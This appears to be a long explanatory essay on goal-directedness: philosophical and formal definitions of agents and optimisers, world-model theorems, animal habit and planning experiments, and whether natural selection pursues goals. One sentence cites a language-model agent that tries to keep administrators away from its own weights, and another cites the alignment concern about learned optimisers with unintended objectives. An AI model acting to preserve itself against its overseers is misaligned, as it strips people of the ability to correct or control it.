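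A bacterium arguably meets all three conditions. It builds its membrane from what it takes in, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that builds it, so the bacterium sets its own boundary. It uses its own energy to swim and adjusts its swimming to the food around it. It also has something at stake, because it falls apart if it goes too long without food. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even a very simple organism has the goal of continuing to exist, and can have that goal without representing it.

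A thermostat does not seem to qualify as a goal-directed agent. Whoever installs it decides whether the furnace is part of the system. It switches when the room reaches a temperature that a person chose. A cold room is bad for the people in it but does not harm the thermostat.

Keeping itself going isn't enough to make a system an agent either. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs, but it does nothing different when the wax runs low. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore also require an agent to adaptively regulate its interactions with its surroundings.

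The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the view of Barandiaran and colleagues implies that artificial systems lack even minimal agency. The language-model agent that tries to keep administrators away from its own weights is an awkward case for this view, because it works for its own continuation. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that it has no metabolism and that its files would stay on the disk if it did nothing, whereas the bacterium has to keep working to exist.

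It isn't obvious why self-maintenance should decide whether something has a goal. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies of it, and many salmon die soon after they spawn, so animals pursue ends that don't keep them alive. Even if these ends belong to the animal because it is a self-maintaining body, something other than self-maintenance has to explain what the ends are.

McGregor, who later helped to formalise the intentional stance, objected in 2016 that the three conditions are hard to state mathematically. He preferred to interpret systems from the outside. Ohmura and colleagues reply that predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that makes it do that. This is true, but the dispute is about whether having a goal requires one particular mechanism.

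### Search against a stored objective

In the AI alignment paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by its internal structure. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective, and if the system itself explicitly represents that objective. They wanted to describe the danger that training might produce a network that runs its own search, guided by an objective its designers didn't choose.

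Two thermostats show what this definition adds to a behavioural one. The first follows a rule that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The second stores the number 20 and a small model in which the temperature rises by one degree with the heating on and falls by one degree with it off. It calculates both results and picks the one closer to 20, choosing "off" if they tie. At 19 degrees, it predicts 20 with the heating on and 18 with it off, so it turns the heating on. The two thermostats do the same thing at every whole-degree temperature, but only the second is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

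AlphaGo's policy network is a harder test. It plays well, and Orseau and colleagues counted it as an agent, but if it does no search, it isn't an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

Calling the network an agent helps an observer predict its next move, but she can better predict what will happen when the objective changes if she also knows that it isn't an optimiser.

If you negate the score in a chess program that searches, it immediately starts playing to lose. The Go network has no separate part that holds the objective, so you would have to retrain it to make it play to lose.

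The network may have learned to search even though its designers didn't program it to. A network can do a lot of calculation between input and output, and some of that might amount to comparing a few continuations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cite evidence that some networks trained without an explicit model learn to plan anyway. The amount of search also varies, since a program can compare two moves or two million. The definition therefore has its own borderline cases.

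### What if actions had different effects?

Suppose an electrician wires both thermostats backwards, so that "on" now cools the room. The first thermostat keeps following its rule, so a cold room gets colder. The second would also make a cold room colder while it used its old model, but if someone corrected the model, it would reverse its choices without any change to its goal.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently (quoted in Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, 2025).

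In a thought experiment, a mouse stands in the middle of an icy corridor with cheese at one end. Whichever way it steps, it slides the opposite way with probability *q*, so it reaches the cheese with probability 1 − *q* if it steps towards it and *q* if it steps away. An experimenter lets the mouse practise on a floor where *q* = 0.1 and then on one where *q* = 0.9. It learns to step towards the cheese on the first floor and away from it on the second, so it succeeds 90% of the time on both. A clockwork mouse that always sets off towards the smell of the cheese succeeds 90% of the time on the first floor and 10% on the second.

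Kenton and colleagues represent such a case as a causal diagram with two layers. The lower layer shows where the cheese is, which way the mouse steps, where it ends up and whether it eats. The upper layer shows the mechanism behind each of these, including the slipperiness of the floor and the rule by which the mouse chooses. If changing the slipperiness changes the mouse's rule, the diagram has an arrow from the slipperiness to the rule. The clockwork mouse's diagram has no such arrow, because its rule stays the same. The ice acts only after the mouse has stepped, so an arrow is evidence that the mouse steps as it does because of what will follow.

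A further test can show which consequence the mouse is after. The mouse cares where it ends up, but it would presumably stop caring if its position no longer affected whether it ate. It would still respond to changes in what eating was like.

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer because an arrow is either in the diagram or not. A mouse that reverses its policy gets the same arrow as one whose rate of stepping towards the cheese falls from 80% to 79%. Researchers could measure the size of the shift instead, but that would be a different definition.

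It is also easier to show that a system is an agent than to show that it isn't. The ideal policy is the same for every *q* below one half, so an experimenter who compared floors with *q* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.3 might see no change and wrongly conclude that the mouse wasn't an agent. A change in policy might also have nothing to do with the goal, as when ice gets into the clockwork. Miehling and colleagues partly deal with this by requiring the change to maintain or improve performance.

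Whether a system adapts also depends on when the world changes. Changing the rules of Go before training produces a different policy, but changing them after training leaves the network's policy the same. So the network together with its training process adapts, while the finished network may not. An ordinary thermostat together with its engineer adapts for the same reason.

Miehling and colleagues turn the definition into a spectrum they call functional agency, with three parts: generating actions towards an objective, modelling how actions relate to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat because it has no outcome model and can't adapt. A self-driving car models what steering and braking will do, and people can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. The spectrum has a minimum requirement, which is a little vague. For example,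 they credit a language model only with correlations between prompts and responses, and it isn't clear why that counts as an outcome model.

### Does behaving like an agent require being built like one?

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. If it does, the dispute between behavioural and structural definitions matters much less, because both would count the same systems as agents.

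*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tries to make the question precise. It defines agent-like behaviour as performing well across a wide range of environments, and agent-like structure as having three parts: a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

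The chess program that looks up its moves in a table is the obvious counterexample, but such a table would be very long. Suppose a mouse passes thirty junctions and smells cheese on the left or the right at each. A table with a row for every possible sequence of thirty smells needs 2<sup>30</sup> rows, about a billion. A limit on the length of the policy's description rules out such a table.

It doesn't rule out reflexes. The rule "turn towards the smell" fits on one line and does everything the table does. Similarly, a robot that keeps its hand on the left wall will get through every loop-free maze without a model, plan or values. The range of environments therefore has to be wide enough that no simple trick works in all of them, and nobody has said exactly how wide that is.

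A search program presumably filled in any such table we might encounter, so one could also look for the structure in the table's history. But that changes the question, because the agent would then be whatever made the table.

The formalization treats structure as a matter of degree. The hoped-for result would take a system's size, running time and performance and give the least agent structure it could have. According to the post, there isn't yet a theorem, or even a conjecture precise enough to prove. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* reports a partial result for policies modelled as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Dovetail, a research group working on the question, points out in *Agent structure problem* that a negative answer would also be useful, because it would mean that a system could perform reliably in many environments without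 being built like an agent, and such a system might be safer.

### What a competent agent must have learned

There is a theorem about whether an agent needs a world model, but none about whether it must contain its goal. Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned a model of the world, whether or not anyone gave it one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no inner representation of the world, because the world is its own best model.

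Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent can reach any state from any other and has at least two actions, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay fixed. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities.

The agent receives a goal as an input and responds with actions. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the window, then the door, then the window again", and the number of steps in the sequence is its depth, *n*. A goal can also include alternatives, either of which counts as success. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible chance of achieving some goal is 60% and δ = 0.5, the agent must have at least a 30% chance of achieving it.

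The proof works by giving the agent bets. Suppose stepping right on a floor succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent must choose whether to aim for at most *r* successes or more than *r* in its next ten attempts to step right from the same square. Its first action shows which outcome it is pursuing. When *r* = 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 0.68, so a perfect agent chooses that. When *r* = 8, the chance of at most eight is 0.62, so it switches. An observer who sees it switch at eight out of ten can estimate the probability as roughly 0.8 without looking at the floor.

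An imperfect agent may switch in a slightly different place, which makes the estimate less exact. If *P* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.8, this gives the following limits on the error.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
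| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Depth can make up for unreliability. An agent that falls 90% short of the best possible on goals of depth 1,001 must still have learned this probability about as accurately as one that falls only 10% short on goals of depth 101. But an agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.5 is about 0.006, six times the probability.

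Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved with depth at about the rate in the formula.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. The mouse should step right whether its chances of cheese are 0.9 on the right and 0.8 on the left, or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals. Policies for longer goals reveal more because the agent has to compare combinations of events, and the results of those comparisons depend on the actual probabilities.

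Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that this can take only a few comparisons. On the same floor, seven successes in a row have a probability of 0.21, a single failure 0.20, and eight successes in a row 0.17. A perfect agent therefore prefers seven successes to one failure, and one failure to eight successes. These two choices are enough to show that the probability of success on a single attempt is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

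Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose between two opposite bets by tossing a coin would win half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

The extension to agents that can't fully see their surroundings is stranger. Even a blindfolded mouse must know the probabilities, because the goals concern where it is, not what it perceives. It can wander at random until it happens to complete the sequence, perhaps without noticing, and it uses its knowledge only to choose which bet to take. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if slowness carried a penalty. The second limitation is serious because real animals are usually short of time.

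### In what sense the model is inside

"World model" can mean several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. When Richens and colleagues say that an agent has a world model, they mean that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. They say they haven't shown that the agent uses this information to plan.

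An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would therefore contain a world model too. The theorem is based only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish the searching chess program from its table any better than MEG can. To find out whether a network has a model that it uses, researchers have to examine the network itself, for example by training probes to read its internal activity.

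The theorem is still stronger than a similar, older one. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby showed only that such a regulator is deterministic, which would be true even of one that does the same thing in every state.

The theorem also does not show that an agent must contain its goal. Someone else supplies the goals, and the agent must be able to pursue any of them on request. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish systems that switch between goals from systems that generate their own, and the theorem does not require an agent to generate its own. A person who devoted her life to a single aim might not meet the theorem's conditions.

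### General and narrow agents

Under the theorem, what an agent must know increases by degrees as its goals get longer, so there is no sharp boundary between narrow systems and general ones. An agent with only one-step goals needs no model, and an agent with slightly longer goals needs to know very little. At a depth of two and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error for our floor is about 0.6, which rules out hardly anything. In Cifuentes's version, the simplest bet, one success against one failure, shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. Each deeper goal narrows the range a little more.

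The line is also awkward for some narrow systems, such as a chess program that searches. The program has a model of its small world, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it can pursue only one goal. The ability to achieve many goals is a reason to expect a model, but a system can have a model without that ability.

"General" here also means general across goals within a single environment. An agent that could carry out any sequence of errands in one 20-state maze would meet the theorem's conditions even if it were useless anywhere else. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that adapting to a wide enough range of changes in the environment requires a causal model, and Richens and colleagues argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a robot presses a switch that turns on both a lamp and a fan. To plan for any goal in that room,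 it needs to know only what follows from pressing the switch. If somebody takes out the bulb, it also needs to know whether the fan's power runs through the lamp.

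## Do animals pursue goals in the way humans do?

Many people's favourite evidence for a gulf between animals and people is the digger wasp, which supposedly inspects her burrow over and over without end. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the genus name *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks intelligent but is really mechanical, and Dennett used the story in his books and papers for about thirty years.

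### The wasp and the cricket

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first did the experiment, waited until a wasp was in her burrow and then moved her cricket a few inches away. He did this forty times, and each time she dragged the cricket back to the entrance and went down alone again. But as Keijzer found, Fabre also tried it on a second colony of the same species, where the wasps began to drag the cricket straight in after a few repetitions. Fabre, who opposed the theory of evolution and thought instinct was fixed, treated the second colony as an exception. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a related wasp on three days. She stopped making the extra inspection after four repetitions on the first two days and after seven on the third.

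A 1931 popular science book described Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, the engineer who brought the story to cognitive scientists in 1963, cited that book but reported only Fabre's result.

In the most careful version of the experiment, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as fifteen positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

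The repetition may also be less foolish than it looks. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey, and a wasp that skips the visit has to find another way to turn. Brockmann thought the wasps kept repositioning their prey because it easily gets stuck if they pull it in backwards. On sandy slopes, prey slides away even when no experimenter moves it. One wasp lost her caterpillar this way six times. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

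In another wasp species, the inspection clearly affects later behavior. These wasps look after several nests at once and inspect each one, without bringing a caterpillar, before restocking it. Gerard Baerends and his wife gave them artificial plaster nests so that they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The number a wasp found during her inspection affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next.

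People get stuck in routines too. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks up to the door he has used for years, even though he knows that builders recently closed it. He changes course when he notices his mistake, and he does so faster than most of the wasps did.

None of this shows that the wasp drags her cricket home for the sake of her young, because moving the cricket changes its location but not its value to her. Psychologists who study learning in rats have a test that changes how much the animal values a reward.

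### Making the food bad

Some psychologists count an animal's action as goal-directed only if it depends on both the animal's knowledge of what the action causes and how much the animal currently values that result. A hungry rat that presses a lever that delivers food might meet neither condition, because past rewards could have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it.

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food that arrived whatever they did. They then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and the others ill after they ate the free food. Then they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food. The rats that no longer liked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

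Each part of this procedure, called outcome devaluation, rules out an alternative explanation. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference between them. The illness followed eating, not pressing, so it gave the rats no direct reason to avoid the lever. And because no food arrived during the test, the rats couldn't learn then that pressing led to food they now disliked. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

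*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes a gentler version that uses fullness instead of illness. Researchers train a rat to perform two actions, each for a different food, and then let it eat as much as it likes of one of the foods. When they offer both actions without any food, the rat prefers the one that used to produce the other food. This version is better controlled, because a rat that was merely sleepy or full would do less of both actions.

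According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, there is considerable evidence that rodents, primates and some birds respond to changes in what their actions cause and in how much they value the results. If that is enough to have a goal, humans aren't the only animals that have them.

Rats know which action brings a drink, but they apparently have to learn from experience how good that drink is when they are thirsty. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, or the other way round. When researchers later made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats didn't work harder for the sugar water unless they had already drunk some while thirsty.

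### Stored values and worked-out values

AI researchers draw a similar distinction between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner keeps a running score for each action. Suppose that a pellet is worth 1, and that after each press the score *Q* moves a tenth of the way towards the reward:

*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1 × (reward − *Q*).

*Q* starts at zero and reaches about 0.88 after twenty rewarded presses. If the pellets then make the rat ill, their value to the rat might drop to −1, but *Q* stays at 0.88 because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. In a test without food, *Q* falls only when the rat presses and gets nothing, reaching about 0.31 after ten presses. It falls just as fast in a rat that the pellets never made ill.

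A model-based learner stores the fact that pressing brings a pellet separately from the pellet's value. It combines the two when it chooses, so it gets −1 straight away. The rats in the 1981 experiment behaved more like this. They seemed to use a world model, though they needed only a very small one, with a single link from action to result. As with rewiring the two thermostats, changing the circumstances revealed a difference that ordinary performance had hidden.

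Adams found a year later that more practice could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had earned 500 carried on pressing. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes goal-directed actions as performed with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits as performed without one.

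An animal might switch partly because working out consequences takes time. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models an animal that weighs this delay against the benefit of a more accurate choice. Early in training, when its stored scores are unreliable, deliberating is worthwhile. After long practice in a stable environment, deliberating rarely changes the decision, so the animal saves time by relying on the scores. If somebody then poisons the food, the animal keeps seeking it.

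Habits don't exactly match model-free learning. A model-free learner keeps track of how good its actions have been, whereas a pure link between seeing a lever and pressing it needs no values. Outcome devaluation can't distinguish the two, because the rat would keep pressing in either case. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* also points out that researchers can classify the behaviour only in retrospect, from what the animal did in the test.

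### How much practice makes a habit?

A rat can therefore press the same lever as a goal-directed action one week and as a habit the next. But the amount of practice doesn't reliably predict when this happens. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 11, 11 and 10 rats for 2, 8 and 16 days. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less for a devalued food. The usual account, that habits form with practice, fits the habit-like behaviour of the 16-day group, but the 2-day group had little time to form a habit.

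In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but had lost this sensitivity by the sixth. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions, pressing less if they had just had alcohol.

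Dickinson proposed in 1985 that what matters is whether the animal experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much reward it gets. In the alcohol experiment, about one press in three produced a reward, so a rat that doubled its pressing would double its reward. Iguchi and colleagues' rats were on a different schedule, in which a reward became available at random about once a minute and the next press collected it. A rat on that schedule gets about 0.91 rewards a minute if it presses ten times a minute at random moments, and 0.95 if it presses twenty times. With so little connection between effort and reward, it wouldn't be surprising if the rat stopped keeping track of why it was pressing.

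This explains the contrast between the two schedules fairly well, but not why the rats with only two days of training ignored the devaluation. An animal may fail the test because it has formed a habit or because it hasn't yet learned what its action does.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

If people have the same two kinds of control as rats, overtraining should give them habits too. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried to show this five times and failed each time (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018).

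In the first experiment, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a pedal on the same side. Thirty-six of them had two practice trials with each signal, and the other 38 had 33 trials. The researchers then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine and told the students so. Students acting out of habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist. Pressing for the disconnected wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other, and the extra practice did not significantly change this pattern.

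The second experiment used unpleasant noises and gave three groups of 24 people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. Pressing for the devalued side fell by 79%. The people with the most practice were, if anything, slightly better at adjusting than those with 48 trials. The third experiment compared signals that 43 people had seen 32 times with signals they had seen 160 times. The last two experiments tried to repeat the only published success, in which people who practiced for three days were less sensitive to being full of a snack than people who practiced for one.

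These failures are weaker evidence than they might seem. In the first experiment, a statistical comparison favoured "practice makes no difference" by less than two to one, and 160 repetitions is far fewer than the number of times people walk through their own front doors. Nor do the failures show that people have no habits. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) found that people who had to hold other information in mind during the test were worse at stopping themselves from responding to signals for devalued rewards. So goal-directed control may often mask existing habits.

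Others are less convinced that laboratory tests have measured human habits at all. *Kicking the habit (2018)* re-examined a test that de Wit had used earlier, and found that people knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have controlled behaviour that looked habitual.

Brain evidence suggests that rats and people share some of the systems behind goal-directed control and habit. In rats, researchers can disrupt either one by damaging different brain areas. In people, de Wit and colleagues note that stronger connections between the caudate (a structure deep in the brain) and part of the prefrontal cortex went with better performance on a devaluation task, while stronger connections between the neighbouring putamen and an area that prepares movements went with worse performance. People may well be better than rats at overriding a habit, but that looks like a difference in the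 balance between two systems that both species have.

### Saving a tool for tomorrow

A rat that presses a lever for food is usually already hungry. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that only humans can act for the sake of a need they don't have yet.

In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food out of a device. They then blocked the device and let the apes choose among suitable and unsuitable tools before the apes left the room. An hour later, the apes could return and use any tool they had brought back. They took, kept and returned with suitable tools more often than expected by chance, and in a second experiment they did so after 14 hours. This shows that the apes prepared for a future opportunity, but they might have wanted the food the whole time, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis that animals can't plan for a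 need they don't currently feel.

Western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it, may plan for future needs. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby and colleagues (2007) kept the birds in one compartment on some mornings, where they got breakfast, and in another on other mornings, where they got none. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them nuts they could store. The jays put more of the nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. They had never had a chance to store food there before, so no past reward could have taught them to do it. But a jay might have an inherited tendency to hide food wherever it remembers being hungry, without any thought of the next morning.

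In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested ravens on tasks that didn't involve hiding food. The ravens learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a token with a person for food. They then picked the stone or the token out from useless objects and used it after delays of up to 17 hours, often even when they could have had a smaller treat immediately. Wild ravens aren't known to use tools or barter, so an instinct for hiding food doesn't easily explain the result.

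The apes' and ravens' choice of tools is easier to explain by training. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated both experiments with a learning model that involves no planning. It uses conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly leads to a reward becomes rewarding in its own right. Food makes using the tool valuable, which makes having the tool valuable, which makes picking it up valuable. The simulated animal therefore picks the tool from among useless objects because of the tool's acquired value, much as a rat keeps pressing its lever because of the running score *Q*. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both experiments.

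Lind concluded only that associative learning could account for the results. A devaluation test could help decide whether it does. Suppose an ape learned that one tool produces grapes and another produces nuts, and then lost its appetite for grapes. It should keep saving the first tool if that tool had become valuable in itself, but switch to the second if it saves tools for what they will produce. Even then, the experimenter would have to make what the ape wants tomorrow differ from what it wants today, which is difficult because the ape can't be told what will happen tomorrow.

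Some spiders can also plan a route to prey and follow it after the prey is out of sight. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, put jumping spiders on a tower from which they could see two boxes, only one of which held prey. Water surrounded the platform below, so the only dry routes to the boxes were two roundabout walkways. Once a spider had climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose correctly more often than not. Frankfurt's spider only had to guide its own legs, but these spiders also seem to have remembered a destination. This is strong evidence against the idea that small animals merely react to what is in front of them, though it concerns only one skill, which these spiders depend on for hunting.

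### What might still set humans apart

Humans and at least some other animals seem to differ only in degree in how they act on knowledge of consequences, adjust when the value of an outcome changes, and fall into habits. The same is probably true of preparing for the future a few hours ahead, although researchers still dispute what explains this behavior. Other abilities are more likely to mark a sharp difference.

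One difference is open-ended planning. The apes, ravens and spiders each prepared for a kind of situation that training or evolution had already equipped them for. A woman saving for retirement is preparing for something she has never experienced, by means unrelated to how her ancestors found food, and next year she might use the same ability to plan a wedding. None of these experiments shows an animal planning across such different domains, but none was designed to test this, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

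Language is another possible difference, and the devaluation experiments illustrate what it adds. The thirsty rats had to taste sugar water before they would work harder for it, and Adams and Dickinson had to make their rats ill. The students with the pedals only needed to be told that one wrist was safe. Through language, people can learn what an action causes or what a result is worth without experiencing it themselves, and they can take on goals they would never have found on their own.

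The third candidate is cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last, until people can do things nobody could have invented alone. Here too, some of the evidence has shifted towards continuity between humans and other animals. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box that bees had to open in two steps, with no reward for the first. Bees on their own never solved it, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. About a third of the untrained bees paired with a demonstrator learned to open the box without that extra reward. The bees learned something they couldn't discover for themselves, but humans had supplied the innovation, and the bees didn't improve it.

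These candidates are hard to separate. The woman saving for retirement relies on arithmetic, contracts and pension funds that other people invented and explained to her in words. When researchers compare an educated adult with an ape, they are partly comparing what each has gained from others, so a large gap in what they can plan needn't mean an equally large gap in how their brains pursue goals.

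## Does natural selection pursue a goal?

Natural selection has no brain, but it produced the brain and eyes that a jumping spider uses to plan its detour. People often talk about selection as if it had goals. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, describes the popular version, in which "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the others. Most biologists would call this a figure of speech, but there is a serious argument that selection has something in common with minds.

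### Improbable designs

In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky described natural selection and human intelligence as optimisation processes, meaning processes that hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Cars and cats are both small targets in this sense, because their parts, put together at random, would almost certainly not form any kind of vehicle or living animal. Human engineers produced the cars, while the cats are a result of natural selection.

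Selection gets such results by repeatedly keeping small improvements. Suppose a design has twenty yes-or-no features that all have to be right. Blind guessing would take about a million attempts on average (2<sup>20</sup>). Suppose instead that the design starts with ten features wrong, and each attempt changes one feature at random and keeps the change only if it helps. When *k* features are still wrong, the next change helps with probability *k*/20, so the expected number of attempts is 20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1), or about 59. This works only if each correct feature helps by itself. If the features are useless until all twenty are right, no single change helps and the design never improves.

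Yudkowsky accepted that the comparison between evolution and people is approximate, since neither has a consistent utility function. He attributed to natural selection an implicit preference for more efficient replicators. But a process's optimisation power depends on which preferences we attribute to it, so we need a reason to think this preference is the right one.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

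Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways biologists use the idea of an agent. They may treat an evolved organism as an agent, as when they say that a cactus grows spines to survive hungry animals, or they may treat selection itself as an agent that picks the best variants. Okasha thinks that biologists often have good reason to treat organisms as agents, but that treating selection as one tends to cause confusion.

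Okasha counts an organism as agent-like only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness (roughly, how many offspring it can expect to leave). Some flowering plants fall short. Their mitochondria, structures in the cell that carry a few genes of their own, usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops the plant from making pollen can therefore spread even if it harms the plant's other genes. Wilson, who reviewed Okasha's book, replies that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires and we still call them agents, so a plant can presumably have a few such genes and still count as agent-like.

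Selection itself seems to do much worse on this test. It makes owls better at hearing voles and voles better at avoiding owls, so a single agent responsible for both would be working against itself. Treating selection as a separate process in each lineage, each with its own goal, doesn't remove the problem, because conflict can occur within a lineage too. As Okasha told Carroll in *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, a group with many altruists will probably outcompete a group of selfish individuals, but within each group the selfish members do better than the altruists. The early models assumed that groups last for many individual generations, which lets selfishness take over before competition between groups can have much effect. Some biologists now think that selection between groups matters more than those models implied. Either way, the outcome depends on the balance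 between two opposing tendencies, and it's hard to see which would be the goal.

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) defends the language of agency as useful. People can easily solve some logical problems when they are framed in terms of agents with goals, but struggle with the same problems in other forms. Gardner argues that biologists who think of organisms as agents will similarly notice patterns they would miss if they only tracked gene frequencies. This is a good argument for treating organisms as agents, but it doesn't support treating selection as one. According to a summary of a later paper by Okasha, *Concepts of agency in biology*, biologists who treat things as if they were agents usually mean organisms, and sometimes genes or groups, but not the evolutionary process. Veit agrees with Okasha that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though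 he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

### Does selection maximise fitness?

If selection has a goal, fitness is the obvious candidate. The fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, seems to support this. Grafen explains in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that the theorem covers only the change in average fitness that selection itself causes. The rate of this change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variation in fitness that someone could predict by adding up the separate effects of each individual's genes. A variance can't be negative, so this part of the change can never lower average fitness.

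The theorem is easiest to see in asexual organisms. If a variant makes up a share *p* of the population and has fitness *w*, and the average fitness is *w̄*, its share in the next generation is *pw*/*w̄*. As long as each variant's fitness stays the same, the average rises by the variance in fitness divided by *w̄*. Suppose half the population leaves two offspring each and the other half leaves four. The average is 3 and the variance is 1. In the next generation the more fertile variant makes up two thirds of the population, so the average is 3⅓. The rise of ⅓ equals the variance divided by the original average.

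*What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection and what was it for?* defends the view that the theorem is true if we use its terms strictly as Fisher defined them. Many people have taken it to be false, apparently because average fitness doesn't always rise, but Fisher didn't claim that it does. He added the effects of crowding and of a deteriorating environment, which can outweigh the effect of selection.

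The surroundings can deteriorate because of selection itself. Suppose individuals meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Their payoffs are numbers of offspring, who behave like their parents. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, then on average

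- a cooperator leaves 3*p* offspring;
- a defector leaves 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* offspring;
- the population as a whole leaves 1 + 3*p* − *p*² offspring per individual.

The defectors' lead, 1 + *p*, is positive whatever the mix, so the share of cooperators always falls, and the population average falls with it.

| Share of cooperators | Offspring of a cooperator | Offspring of a defector | Population average |
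|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 100% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
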